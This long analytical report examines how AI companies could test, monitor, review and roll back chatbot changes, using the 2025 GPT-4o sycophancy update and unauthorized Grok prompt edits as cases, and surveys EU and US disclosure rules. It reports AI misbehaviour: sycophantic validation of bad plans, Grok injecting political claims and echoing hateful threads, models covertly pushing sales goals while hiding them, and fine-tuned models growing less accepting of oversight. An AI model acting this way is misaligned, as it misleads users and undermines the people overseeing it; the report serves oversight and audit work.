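OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucinations, health, deception and bias, but its table of contents lists none on sycophancy. In the most closely related test, simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance on the chatbot, and OpenAI checks every reply against its policies. On emotional reliance, 98.1% of GPT-5.5's replies complied, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5.4. On self-harm, compliance fell from 97.7% to 93.7%.

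OpenAI released the model anyway and does not give a passing score for these tests. The 93.7% score may have been above an internal minimum, or OpenAI may not have set one.

The card also describes a method that would work well for testing sycophancy. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model rewrite the final answer. Software then labels the new answers, and OpenAI uses the labels to estimate how often the model will deceive users or produce disallowed content. Real conversations contain many of the shaky plans and grievances that the April model encouraged, including some that test writers might not think to invent. OpenAI cautions that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

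OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to build a sycophancy evaluation, at least for GPT-5. It is harder to tell whether a bad result can now stop a launch, as OpenAI promised in May 2025, because the leaderboard lists GPT-5's scores without a limit that the model had to meet. Outsiders also rarely hear about any models OpenAI holds back.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), an outside comparison, tested how models respond to people describing conflicts at work and in their personal lives. xAI's Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus got moderate-to-high sycophancy scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked lowest. Ten language models rated the responses. Each applied the six-item scale consistently, but their ratings could still differ from human judgments.

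### Whether a test would have stopped the April update

Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests". He also asked what such tests would have shown.

A test of whether ChatGPT abandoned correct answers under pressure might well have missed the problem. Users complained that it encouraged their bad plans, which a model can do without changing a correct answer. Most published tests at the time relied on users stating a belief that the tester could check. Cheng and colleagues ran the ELEPHANT evaluations between March and September 2025, so OpenAI couldn't have used the finished results in April.

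OpenAI would have had to write its own questions, and its Model Behavior team could have done so. The team reportedly found the new model too eager to validate users. It could have tested for this with a few hundred questions in which people describe bad plans, much like the one a user asked about a soggy cereal cafe.

The test also had to run on the finished model, because OpenAI suspects that the sycophancy came from combining its changes. Ideally the test would have included ChatGPT's system prompt and memory as well, since a model that scores well without them may not score well in the product. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapted ELEPHANT's questions to compare models' answers in chat interfaces with their answers through APIs, which lack the chat product's usual instructions, and found that the results differed.

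OpenAI needed to set a limit on sycophancy before it saw the test result. Otherwise, people who wanted to launch could have argued that 16% wasn't much worse than 10%. Altman had complained that more than one recent update made ChatGPT too flattering, so OpenAI needed a fixed ceiling as well as a comparison with the previous version. A rule that a new version mustn't be clearly more sycophantic than the last can allow a series of small increases. If the rate rises from 10% to 12%, then to 14% and 16%, each step is less than one standard error of the difference with 400 questions per version, so every update passes even though the rate rises by 6 points overall.

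The limit also had to override favourable user data. A sycophancy test in April would most likely have failed here. OpenAI had used its existing evaluations for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It would probably have used a sycophancy evaluation the same way, leaving managers to weigh a worrying score against an A/B test in which users liked the model.

A good A/B result doesn't justify overlooking a bad sycophancy score, but a company can follow that rule much more easily if it has agreed in advance that a bad score can stop the launch.

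With such a rule and the right questions, a test would probably have stopped the update. Users found the flattery within a day or so by asking ordinary questions, which suggests that even a small test could have detected it. Without the rule, the test would still have given the uneasy experts a measurement to support their concerns, and that might have been enough to stop the update. This is uncertain, because OpenAI's managers launched it despite those experts' objections.

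Temporary fixes, such as OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit, need testing too. Cheng and colleagues later instructed the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to be less sycophantic where appropriate. When posters were at fault, the model accepted their framing much less often but validated them even more, increasing from 76 points above humans to 92.

### Testing changes to Grok's prompt

xAI could have used this kind of testing in 2025, when it was changing Grok's behaviour by editing its prompt. The person who inserted the South Africa instruction in May had already bypassed code review, and would presumably have skipped a voluntary test as well. A test would have prevented the edit from going live only if xAI's software had refused to load any prompt that hadn't passed.

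A company can restrict its bot to tested prompts by using a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters even one character. When a prompt passes, the test system stores its fingerprint. The live bot compares the fingerprint of its current instructions with the stored ones and keeps using the last approved version if there is no match. An automatic test could run in minutes, even at 3:15 in the morning. This system would protect the bot only if the person making the edit couldn't also change the stored fingerprints or turn off the comparison.

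The test would also need suitable questions. A sycophancy test has users express opinions and counts how often the model yields to them. The baseball podcast that asked Grok about Gunnar Henderson hadn't expressed an opinion, and Grok's digression about South African farm attacks didn't flatter anyone, so Grok could have scored perfectly on ELEPHANT and still given that answer.

A test for unprompted political content would have suited the May edit much better. xAI could collect several hundred ordinary posts about sport, television, pets and software, and run them through the complete bot, with search results and the rest of each thread included. A classifier would flag any reply that brought up a political subject the user hadn't mentioned, and staff would read the flagged replies to remove false alarms. The classifier would have to cover politics in general, because nobody writing the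 test in April would have thought to check for "Kill the Boer".

A normal bot should almost never bring up an unrelated political topic, as Grok did after the May edit, so a few confirmed cases would be enough to stop a release. If a bad edit affects a share p of ordinary replies, the chance that n test posts all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 posts, an edit that affects 5% of replies has a 0.6% chance of going unnoticed. An edit that affects 1% of replies has a 37% chance with 100 posts and about a 5% chance with 300. The May edit affected so many replies that a much smaller test would probably have caught it.

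That test would have missed February's edit, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. The effect appeared only when a user asked about the subject. To catch such an edit, xAI would need to ask political questions many times under the old and new prompts and compare the answers and the sources cited, much as the New York Times later did with its 41 questions. Someone would then have to decide which differences were acceptable, which is harder than deciding whether a reply about baseball should mention farm murders.

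July's failure had more in common with sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint "perspective sycophancy". The term fairly describes Grok reading a hateful thread and answering in the same spirit, as the old instructions encouraged it to do. A standard set of questions about planets or family quarrels still wouldn't have exposed the problem. Testers needed to give Grok threads in which people were already abusing Jews or other groups, and measure how often it joined in.

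If the July 7 code change went through xAI's usual tests, those tests lacked the right threads or used too few of them. If the change skipped the tests, better threads wouldn't have helped. xAI could catch a change that skips testing by checking the fingerprint of the complete production prompt, excluding users' posts, instead of checking only the main prompt file's.

If xAI keeps the threads it reran after the July failure and runs them before every change, it should notice the same fault coming back. The threads would be less useful against a new fault. A collection built after May, for instance, would have been full of off-topic remarks about South Africa and might have contained no antisemitic threads.

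Testing also can't prevent a change that the company wants, such as xAI's July instruction about politically incorrect claims. xAI could have tested whether Grok could follow the instruction without endorsing Nazis. But the company decides what counts as a pass, and a test designed by xAI would be very unlikely to fail Grok for being politically incorrect.

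## Change review, live monitoring and rollback

Companies need measures that work on the live system because edits can be released without testing, and even a properly run test can miss a fault. Change review, in which a second person has to approve every edit, is meant to prevent bad changes. Live monitoring of the chatbot's answers detects bad changes that are released anyway, and a rollback to an earlier version reverses them.

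### What a change review needs

xAI already had a review process for prompt edits in May 2025, and someone got round it. If a review depends on employees choosing to follow it, it will catch honest mistakes but won't stop a person who wants to avoid it. A stricter process might work like this:

1. An employee proposes an edit, and software shows the old and new wording side by side.
2. A second person approves it. The software refuses an approval from the author.
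3. A release program copies the approved text to the live system. Employees' own accounts can't write to it.
4. The program logs the author, the approver, the time and the exact wording, and neither person can change the log.
5. Every few minutes, a separate program compares the instructions the live bot is receiving with the approved text and alerts the staff on duty if they differ.

The third step should have stopped the May edit at 3:15 a.m., and if the editor had found a way around it, the fifth would have alerted someone within minutes. xAI would have learned from the log who made the edit. An employee who controls the release program could still turn off all these safeguards, so a different team should run the comparison.

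Companies often let one engineer make urgent fixes without waiting for a colleague's approval, and anyone who can use that route can also misuse it. xAI hasn't said whether the person who edited Grok's prompt in May did so. It would be safer to keep a second approver on call, or to let the urgent edit go live but remove it automatically after an hour unless someone else approves it.

The February edit should have been easy to catch, because a reviewer who read its instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would have understood it immediately. If a reviewer overlooked it among other changes, as The Decoder reported, showing each changed line separately would have helped. In July, the review also needed to cover code that could add instructions to the prompt.

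A review can't stop an edit that the owner approves. Musk had publicly promised to change Grok's political answers, so an xAI reviewer who rejected the new wording would have been overruling the head of the company. A second approver would not have stopped the GPT-4o update either, since OpenAI's managers approved it despite their testers' doubts. OpenAI afterwards promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", which at least requires someone to decide whether the model behaves acceptably as well as whether users like it.

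### Putting test questions to the live system

The simplest form of live monitoring is to send the deployed chatbot a fixed set of questions every hour and compare its answers with earlier ones. As with tests before release, the questions must go through the complete product that users see.

The arithmetic is the same as for test posts before release. If an edit spoils a share p of the answers, the chance that at least one of n questions exposes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 60 questions, the company has about a 95% chance of catching an edit that affects 5% of answers, but only about a 6% chance if the edit affects 0.1%. Raising that 6% to 95% takes about 3,000 questions. When p is small, the number of questions needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/p.

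Almost any set of questions would have exposed the May edit within one round. The February edit affected one subject, who spreads misinformation. If one user question in a thousand concerned that subject, a random set of 60 questions would probably have missed the edit.

The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask. Repeating the same 60 questions every hour doesn't help if none of them is about the affected subject. But one well-chosen question about Musk and misinformation could have exposed the February edit immediately. A company could therefore include in each test questions on a fixed list of subjects where someone might want to slant the answers, such as its owner, its rivals and elections, along with a fresh random sample of ordinary questions.

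The formula also works only if a spoiled answer is recognizable. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. At that rate, eighteen random questions would have had about a 96% chance of including an affected request. But chatbots also give poor answers on normal days, so one more doesn't look like evidence of a bug.

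The other difficulty is false alarms. At sixty questions an hour, or 1,440 a day, software that wrongly flags one answer in a thousand will give staff one or two false alarms daily. Staff can rule out most of these by asking the flagged question again several times, because an instruction like the one in May would keep producing the same strange reply.

OpenAI could have started this kind of monitoring of GPT-4o on the Thursday the rollout began. Instead, it spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback, the same kind of evidence that had misled it in the A/B test. Comparing the new and old versions' answers to a few hundred questions containing bad plans would have been more informative and would not have required a two-day wait.

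### When the baseline moves with the model

A slow drift can go unnoticed if the company replaces its monitoring baseline with every model update, just as small increases can pass a test that compares each version only with the last. Suppose a chatbot endorses bad plans 10% of the time and the rate rises by half a percentage point a week. With 400 questions, comparing each week with the last would almost never reveal the rise. After 20 weeks, the rate would be 20%. A comparison with the first week would then show a difference of about four standard errors, which would be hard to miss.

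A company should keep one old baseline that it never replaces. It should also keep the same grader, because its newest model may have drifted in the same direction as the chatbot it would be judging.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) illustrates how gradually chatbots' answers can change. In the study, several chatbots answered the same political questions every day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For judgments of presidential actions, the average gap between two days' scores grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the interval increased from one day to 25. Scores on a minority of questions moved much more than the average. Some of the movement may reflect changes in the news, since the chatbots could search the web.

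*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar problem in two small open models deliberately trained on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, even though the models had become more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to learn how much of a difference is noise. When a test finds no change, he recommends stating how large a change it could have missed.

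One of Kaplan's models could answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. Its answers seemed unaffected with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers had clearly shifted, and they shifted further as the harmful share grew. A company that monitors a chatbot in only one of these settings may miss what users see in the other.

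Outsiders have a harder time keeping a baseline because the company can withdraw the old model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's political answers differed considerably between releases, but notes that Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so outsiders can't test that 2025 model with new questions.

### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers began testing for secret changes partly because of a worry that a company selling API access to a model could save money by substituting a cheaper version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, or to the same service on two dates, and collects several answers to each prompt.

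A chatbot varies its wording, so the two batches will differ even if nothing has changed. The software takes pairs of answers and counts the positions at which they have the same character. It averages this count for pairs within the old batch, pairs within the new batch, and pairs with one answer from each, and then calculates:

old average + new average − 2 × mixed average

If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same batch match at 20 positions on average, but an old and a new answer match at only 14. The result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To check whether chance could produce a 12, the software can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random batches and recalculate. If almost no shuffle gives a result of 12 or more, the service has probably changed.

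Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting known alterations to a model, such as storing its weights less precisely, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. They then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

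That is cheap for one audit but expensive for hourly monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), which cites Grok's three prompt incidents as motivation, describes a way to monitor a service hourly for about 14 cents a year. Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next words. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one word-piece in reply, and check whether those probabilities have moved by more than their usual fluctuation. In laboratory tests, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

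Researchers monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. One was in an xAI model, and none was in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI didn't reply, and two others declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new chip, so the researchers couldn't tell what had changed without the company's help.

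Most APIs don't return these probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a version that needs only the text. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. But for a few prompts, two words are nearly tied, and the model alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the words stops appearing. The team used a handful of such prompts to follow 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

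These tests can react to trivial prompt changes. *AgentProv* (2026) added a system message containing only a blank space to five open models, and on three of them Gao and colleagues' test reported a different model. That sensitivity is useful for detecting prompt edits, but the test would flag a corrected date as readily as a political instruction. In a scan of 75 services, *AgentProv* also found that 44% departed from the model's official conversation format, and some had added hidden system prompts.

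A company might also send only some users to a different version, as in an A/B test. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. When a cheaper model secretly handled 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most about 7% of the time.

A dishonest company could defeat much of this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider can recognize test queries and answer them with the correct model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids queries that look like tests, but its method requires an authentic copy of the model for comparison, which nobody outside OpenAI had for GPT-4o. For such reasons, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns against treating a pass on Gao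 and colleagues' test as proof that a service is faithful.

A more basic obstacle in the 2025 incidents is that the bot on X and ChatGPT are finished products. A programmer who calls Grok through its API doesn't receive the X bot's prompt, so the May edit might not have affected the API at all. An outsider could publicly post fixed questions to the bot on X, but would have to allow for the effects of search results and the rest of the thread.

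Such a check would have been most useful in July. If outsiders had noticed that Grok's answers changed on the night of July 7 while the published prompt did not, they would have had a reason to look beyond that prompt. With GPT-4o, Altman had announced the update, so a test showing only that something had changed would have added no information.

Outsiders have to study what a chatbot says to learn whether a change is harmful. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether an auditor can recognize a hidden instruction from the replies alone.

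Researchers gave 15 models secret sales goals in the system prompt. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk, and it was right 79% of the time.

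It was much harder to tell whether a sales push came from the operator's instructions or from the model itself. When the prompt also told the model to hide its goal, detectors trained only on openly pursued goals scored 53, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. Training them on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84. That is encouraging for detecting a subtler version of February's edit, but the auditors had thousands of labelled examples of the kind of manipulation they were looking for.

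### Who noticed first

The four incidents give a rough idea of how well detection worked in practice.

| Incident in 2025 | Who noticed first | Time from change to detection | Time from detection to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February, Grok | Users | Unknown, but about a week at most | Short, by xAI's account |
| April, GPT-4o | Users | About three days from the start of the rollout until OpenAI reached its conclusion | Hours for the prompt edit, about two days for the rollback |
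| May, Grok | Users | Hours | Hours |
| July, Grok's code change | Unclear | 13 hours at most | At least three hours, until xAI switched the bot off |

The July entry is based on xAI's statement, which Engadget quotes, that it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of July 8. The change had gone live at about 11 PM the night before. xAI doesn't say whether its own monitors or angry users alerted it. In the other three cases, public complaints came first.

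OpenAI took longest to act, even though Altman had acknowledged the flattery by Saturday. Nobody would defend Grok for answering a question about baseball with talk of farm attacks, but some users liked the new GPT-4o, and OpenAI had to decide whether the complaints outweighed that. A limit agreed beforehand, such as an automatic rollback if the live model endorses more than a certain share of bad plans, would have spared OpenAI some of the debate.

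These times probably understate how long detection takes, because the table includes only changes that somebody found. An edit that biased answers on one subject and left no odd wording could have lasted for months without appearing in the table.

### Undoing the change

The software reads the prompt afresh for each conversation, so once an engineer restores the old wording, the next conversation can use it. The Decoder reports that xAI dealt with the May incident by returning to the previous prompt.

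A model is much harder to replace. Its weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the company has to keep the service running while it loads them onto every server that will use them. Switching too many servers at once may overload the rest. According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

This is why OpenAI patched the prompt first. The edit was a reasonable stopgap because even a partial improvement on Sunday night was better than leaving millions of people with the flattering model until Tuesday, and it didn't interfere with the rollback.

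A quick rollback also requires the company to know what to undo. In July, xAI removed a line from the published prompt, but the old instructions were coming from elsewhere. xAI switched the bot off, which stops the harm whatever the cause, and found the cause afterwards. With a complete log of changes, it could have seen that new code had gone live at 11 PM, a few hours before the worst replies. Undoing that change would have been an obvious first step.

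### What became of xAI's monitoring team

In May 2025, xAI promised a "24/7 monitoring team" in a statement Gizmodo quotes, but it didn't say how large the team would be or when it would start.

The July failure was the team's first serious test. If the team was already at work, it either didn't see the replies overnight or couldn't stop them, since the bot stayed on for 16 hours. The team may have spotted the problem in the morning and kept the bot from running even longer. In its apology, xAI didn't credit the team, but it did say it added more monitoring tools afterwards.

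Reports about xAI's staffing give some reason to doubt its round-the-clock monitoring. HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη Washington Post*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, says the company's safety team had only a few members in the months after Musk left the Trump administration in 2025. Keeping even one person on duty at all times takes at least four or five full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours. However, xAI could have assigned other staff to monitoring, so the size of the safety team isn't conclusive. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", but the remark is anonymous and sweeping, and it doesn't mention the monitors.

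In January 2026, Grok was producing thousands of sexualized images an hour, another problem that monitors should have detected quickly. They may have detected it but lacked permission to intervene, since xAI had instructed Grok in its guidelines to assume good intent.

*Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) is the clearest recent description of monitoring on xAI's website. It describes IncidentWatch, a tool that alerts customer-support staff when many people report the same fault, and explains that the support queue can reveal a problem before the engineers' own alerts do. The tool may well find faults sooner, but it counts complaints and doesn't check Grok's answers, so it still depends on users to notice first. xAI has not publicly identified any bad answer that its promised team caught before users did.

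## What laws and codes require companies to disclose and test

The measures that xAI and OpenAI promised after their failures were voluntary. The European Union, the US government and three states now have rules about what AI companies must disclose, test or report. None of these rules applied in April or May 2025, but the two incidents help show what the rules cover.

Most of the disclosed information goes to a regulator or a government customer. A regulator can obtain a prompt that the company would never post online, but the users and reporters who were first to notice most of the 2025 faults would not see it.

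### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and they can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The duties began on August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could enforce them from a year later, including by demanding information and recalling a model.

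The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI signed all three, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both companies have therefore accepted the rule on system prompts, which is in the safety chapter.

Measure 7.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write a Model Report on the risks and safeguards of each model powerful enough to pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. The report must specify how the company intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

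The company gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and can redact it only where national security law requires. It has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary needn't include the prompt. OpenAI can therefore meet the requirement by giving ChatGPT's prompt to the AI Office without showing it to users.

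The code doesn't specify which prompt it covers when a company uses one model in several products. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the AI Office should receive the prompts for all of the company's own products. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view of certain loaded political questions, but its API prompt did not. Someone who saw only one of these prompts could misjudge the risk of manipulation. Chan is a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, and his reading of the code is not an AI Office ruling.

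Chan also argues that the submitted prompts must match the ones in use. He suggests that the AI Office compare the submitted prompts with those outsiders have extracted, and ask for records of how the company prevents unauthorized edits. After the May incident, such records could have shown how someone bypassed xAI's review.

### Whether a later change triggers an update

A prompt edit doesn't always require a company to update its Model Report. Under Measure 7.6, a company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The examples include further post-training, new tools and serious incidents, but not prompt edits. Otherwise, the company must update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless the models' capabilities and tendencies haven't changed.

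In May 2025, the AI Office would probably have had a copy of Grok's approved prompt, which did not mention South Africa. The inserted instruction was live for only hours. Even if it had triggered an updated report, xAI would have had a "reasonable amount of time" to complete it, then five business days to send it.

The code is stricter about deliberate changes to a model. If such a change requires an updated report, the company must finish that report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. This rule wouldn't have stopped the May edit, which bypassed review.

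The rule might have delayed the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI had retrained the model. But it would have applied only if OpenAI had recognized that the update materially changed the model's systemic risks, and OpenAI thought the update improved the model's personality.

### Manipulation and sycophancy

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks. Samwald and colleagues define it as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must evaluate the model for this risk with methods that are at least state of the art.

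The May edit comes fairly close to that definition, because someone instructed a chatbot with a huge audience to promote a political claim. ChatGPT's flattery fits less well. It misled many people about their own plans, but nobody at OpenAI had set out to change their beliefs. A company could also test whether its model can talk people into false beliefs without testing whether it endorses false beliefs they already hold.

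The code doesn't list sycophancy among its risks. Companies are also meant to consider public mental health when they look for further risks, and OpenAI could reasonably have included sycophancy there, but it could also have left sycophancy out. The code would therefore have required a manipulation test in April 2025, but not necessarily a sycophancy test.

Signatories must also monitor their models after release, including in their own products, which would cover both ChatGPT and the Grok bot on X. The suggested methods include collecting user feedback and watching social media. Those methods would have detected both faults, but only after users started complaining.

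Companies must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators could have tested GPT-4o for flattery under this rule. They might have missed the May edit to Grok's prompt even if they had been testing Grok on the day it was made, because a company may provide access through its API, which doesn't use the X bot's prompt.

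### What the EU code treats as a serious incident

A signatory must report serious incidents involving its model to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
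| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The May edit doesn't clearly qualify. The best argument would be about fundamental rights, since Grok's replies included racially charged claims and, according to xAI, the same edit led to replies questioning the Holocaust's death toll. But the AI Office would have to identify an EU obligation that these replies had breached, and it isn't enough that they were offensive and irrelevant.

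The April update would have qualified as a serious incident only if it had contributed to serious harm, for example by encouraging someone with an eating disorder to starve themselves. The user whom ChatGPT encouraged in this way was only pretending to be ill, so this looks like what the code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss can be grounds for updating the Model Report, but it doesn't trigger the 15-day deadline.

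If the May edit had qualified as a reportable incident, xAI would have had to send the AI Office a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report would have had to explain the root cause, including the inputs behind Grok's answers and any safeguards that had failed. The AI Office could then have learned the exact wording of the inserted instruction, though EU confidentiality rules would have protected the report.

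### Federal rules on "unbiased AI"

US federal guidance deals more directly with political instructions, but only in products that the government buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) instructs agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, and the guidance implements a July 2025 executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

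The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into the model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

That exception could matter a great deal for prompt publication. A secret instruction to promote claims of "white genocide" would violate the principle. But xAI could argue that the exception allows a political instruction posted on GitHub, because users have ready access to it. The memo doesn't explain what counts as ready access, and an agency might answer that few chatbot users will ever look up the prompt.

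Under the memo, agencies can ask for system prompts as evidence of compliance, but don't have to. They must request only an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask for the methods and results of the company's bias tests, and for scores on honesty and accuracy. The company gives this material to the agency, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish it.

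The memo took effect on December 11, 2025, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the principles to its own purchases. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless Vought's office extends it.

If an agency had been using Grok with the May instruction, its staff could have reported the answers, and the agency could have demanded a correction and ended the contract if xAI refused. The memo would have helped less with the GPT-4o update, because praise for a hopeless business idea is bad advice but not clearly a false answer to a factual question. An agency could have asked for honesty scores, but OpenAI could have supplied them without testing for sycophancy.

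### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has an effective date of January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

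| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in October 2026 | In force | Signed, not yet in force | Signed, not yet in force |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

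California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-4o, so outsiders can't be sure the law would have covered it.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require developers to publish system prompts or test for sycophancy.

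Large developers set their own criteria for when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. OpenAI might have decided that the April update didn't qualify. If it had published a report anyway, it could have truthfully reported finding no new catastrophic risk without mentioning flattery.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and the developer's published plan for managing it, so it wouldn't cover an out-of-date copy of Grok's prompt on GitHub. The new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, so they wouldn't ordinarily help an engineer who had found a secret political instruction.

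### Testing the state definition of an incident

California requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill containing the final RAISE Act, uses the same definition. Three of the definition's four categories apply only after injury or catastrophic harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer.

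| Reportable incident | Grok edit, May 2025 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights causes death or bodily injury | No. The edit was unauthorized, but it changed the prompt, and nobody reported an injury | No. OpenAI authorized the change to the weights |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No | No |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | No | No known death or injury |
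| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | No | No |

Neither Grok's remarks about South Africa nor ChatGPT's praise for bad ideas comes close to qualifying as a catastrophic risk. Such a risk has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

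The first category is the closest match for the May edit, which xAI called an "unauthorized modification". But this category covers a model's weights, and Grok's weights hadn't changed. Even if an employee had secretly retrained Grok to promote the same claims, the incident would have been reportable in this category only if someone had died or suffered bodily injury.

The public also wouldn't have learned much from a report, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials will instead publish annual summaries that anonymize and combine the details, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

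### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The Illinois Senate Democrats said in an announcement that companies must also publish redacted versions of the audit reports.

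The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which is mainly about catastrophic risk. If a company's safety plan included controls on who could edit its prompts, an auditor might find that employees could bypass them. Such a finding could have exposed the weakness at xAI before May. But a company can leave prompts out of its plan, and the auditor has no general duty to check whether its chatbot flatters people.

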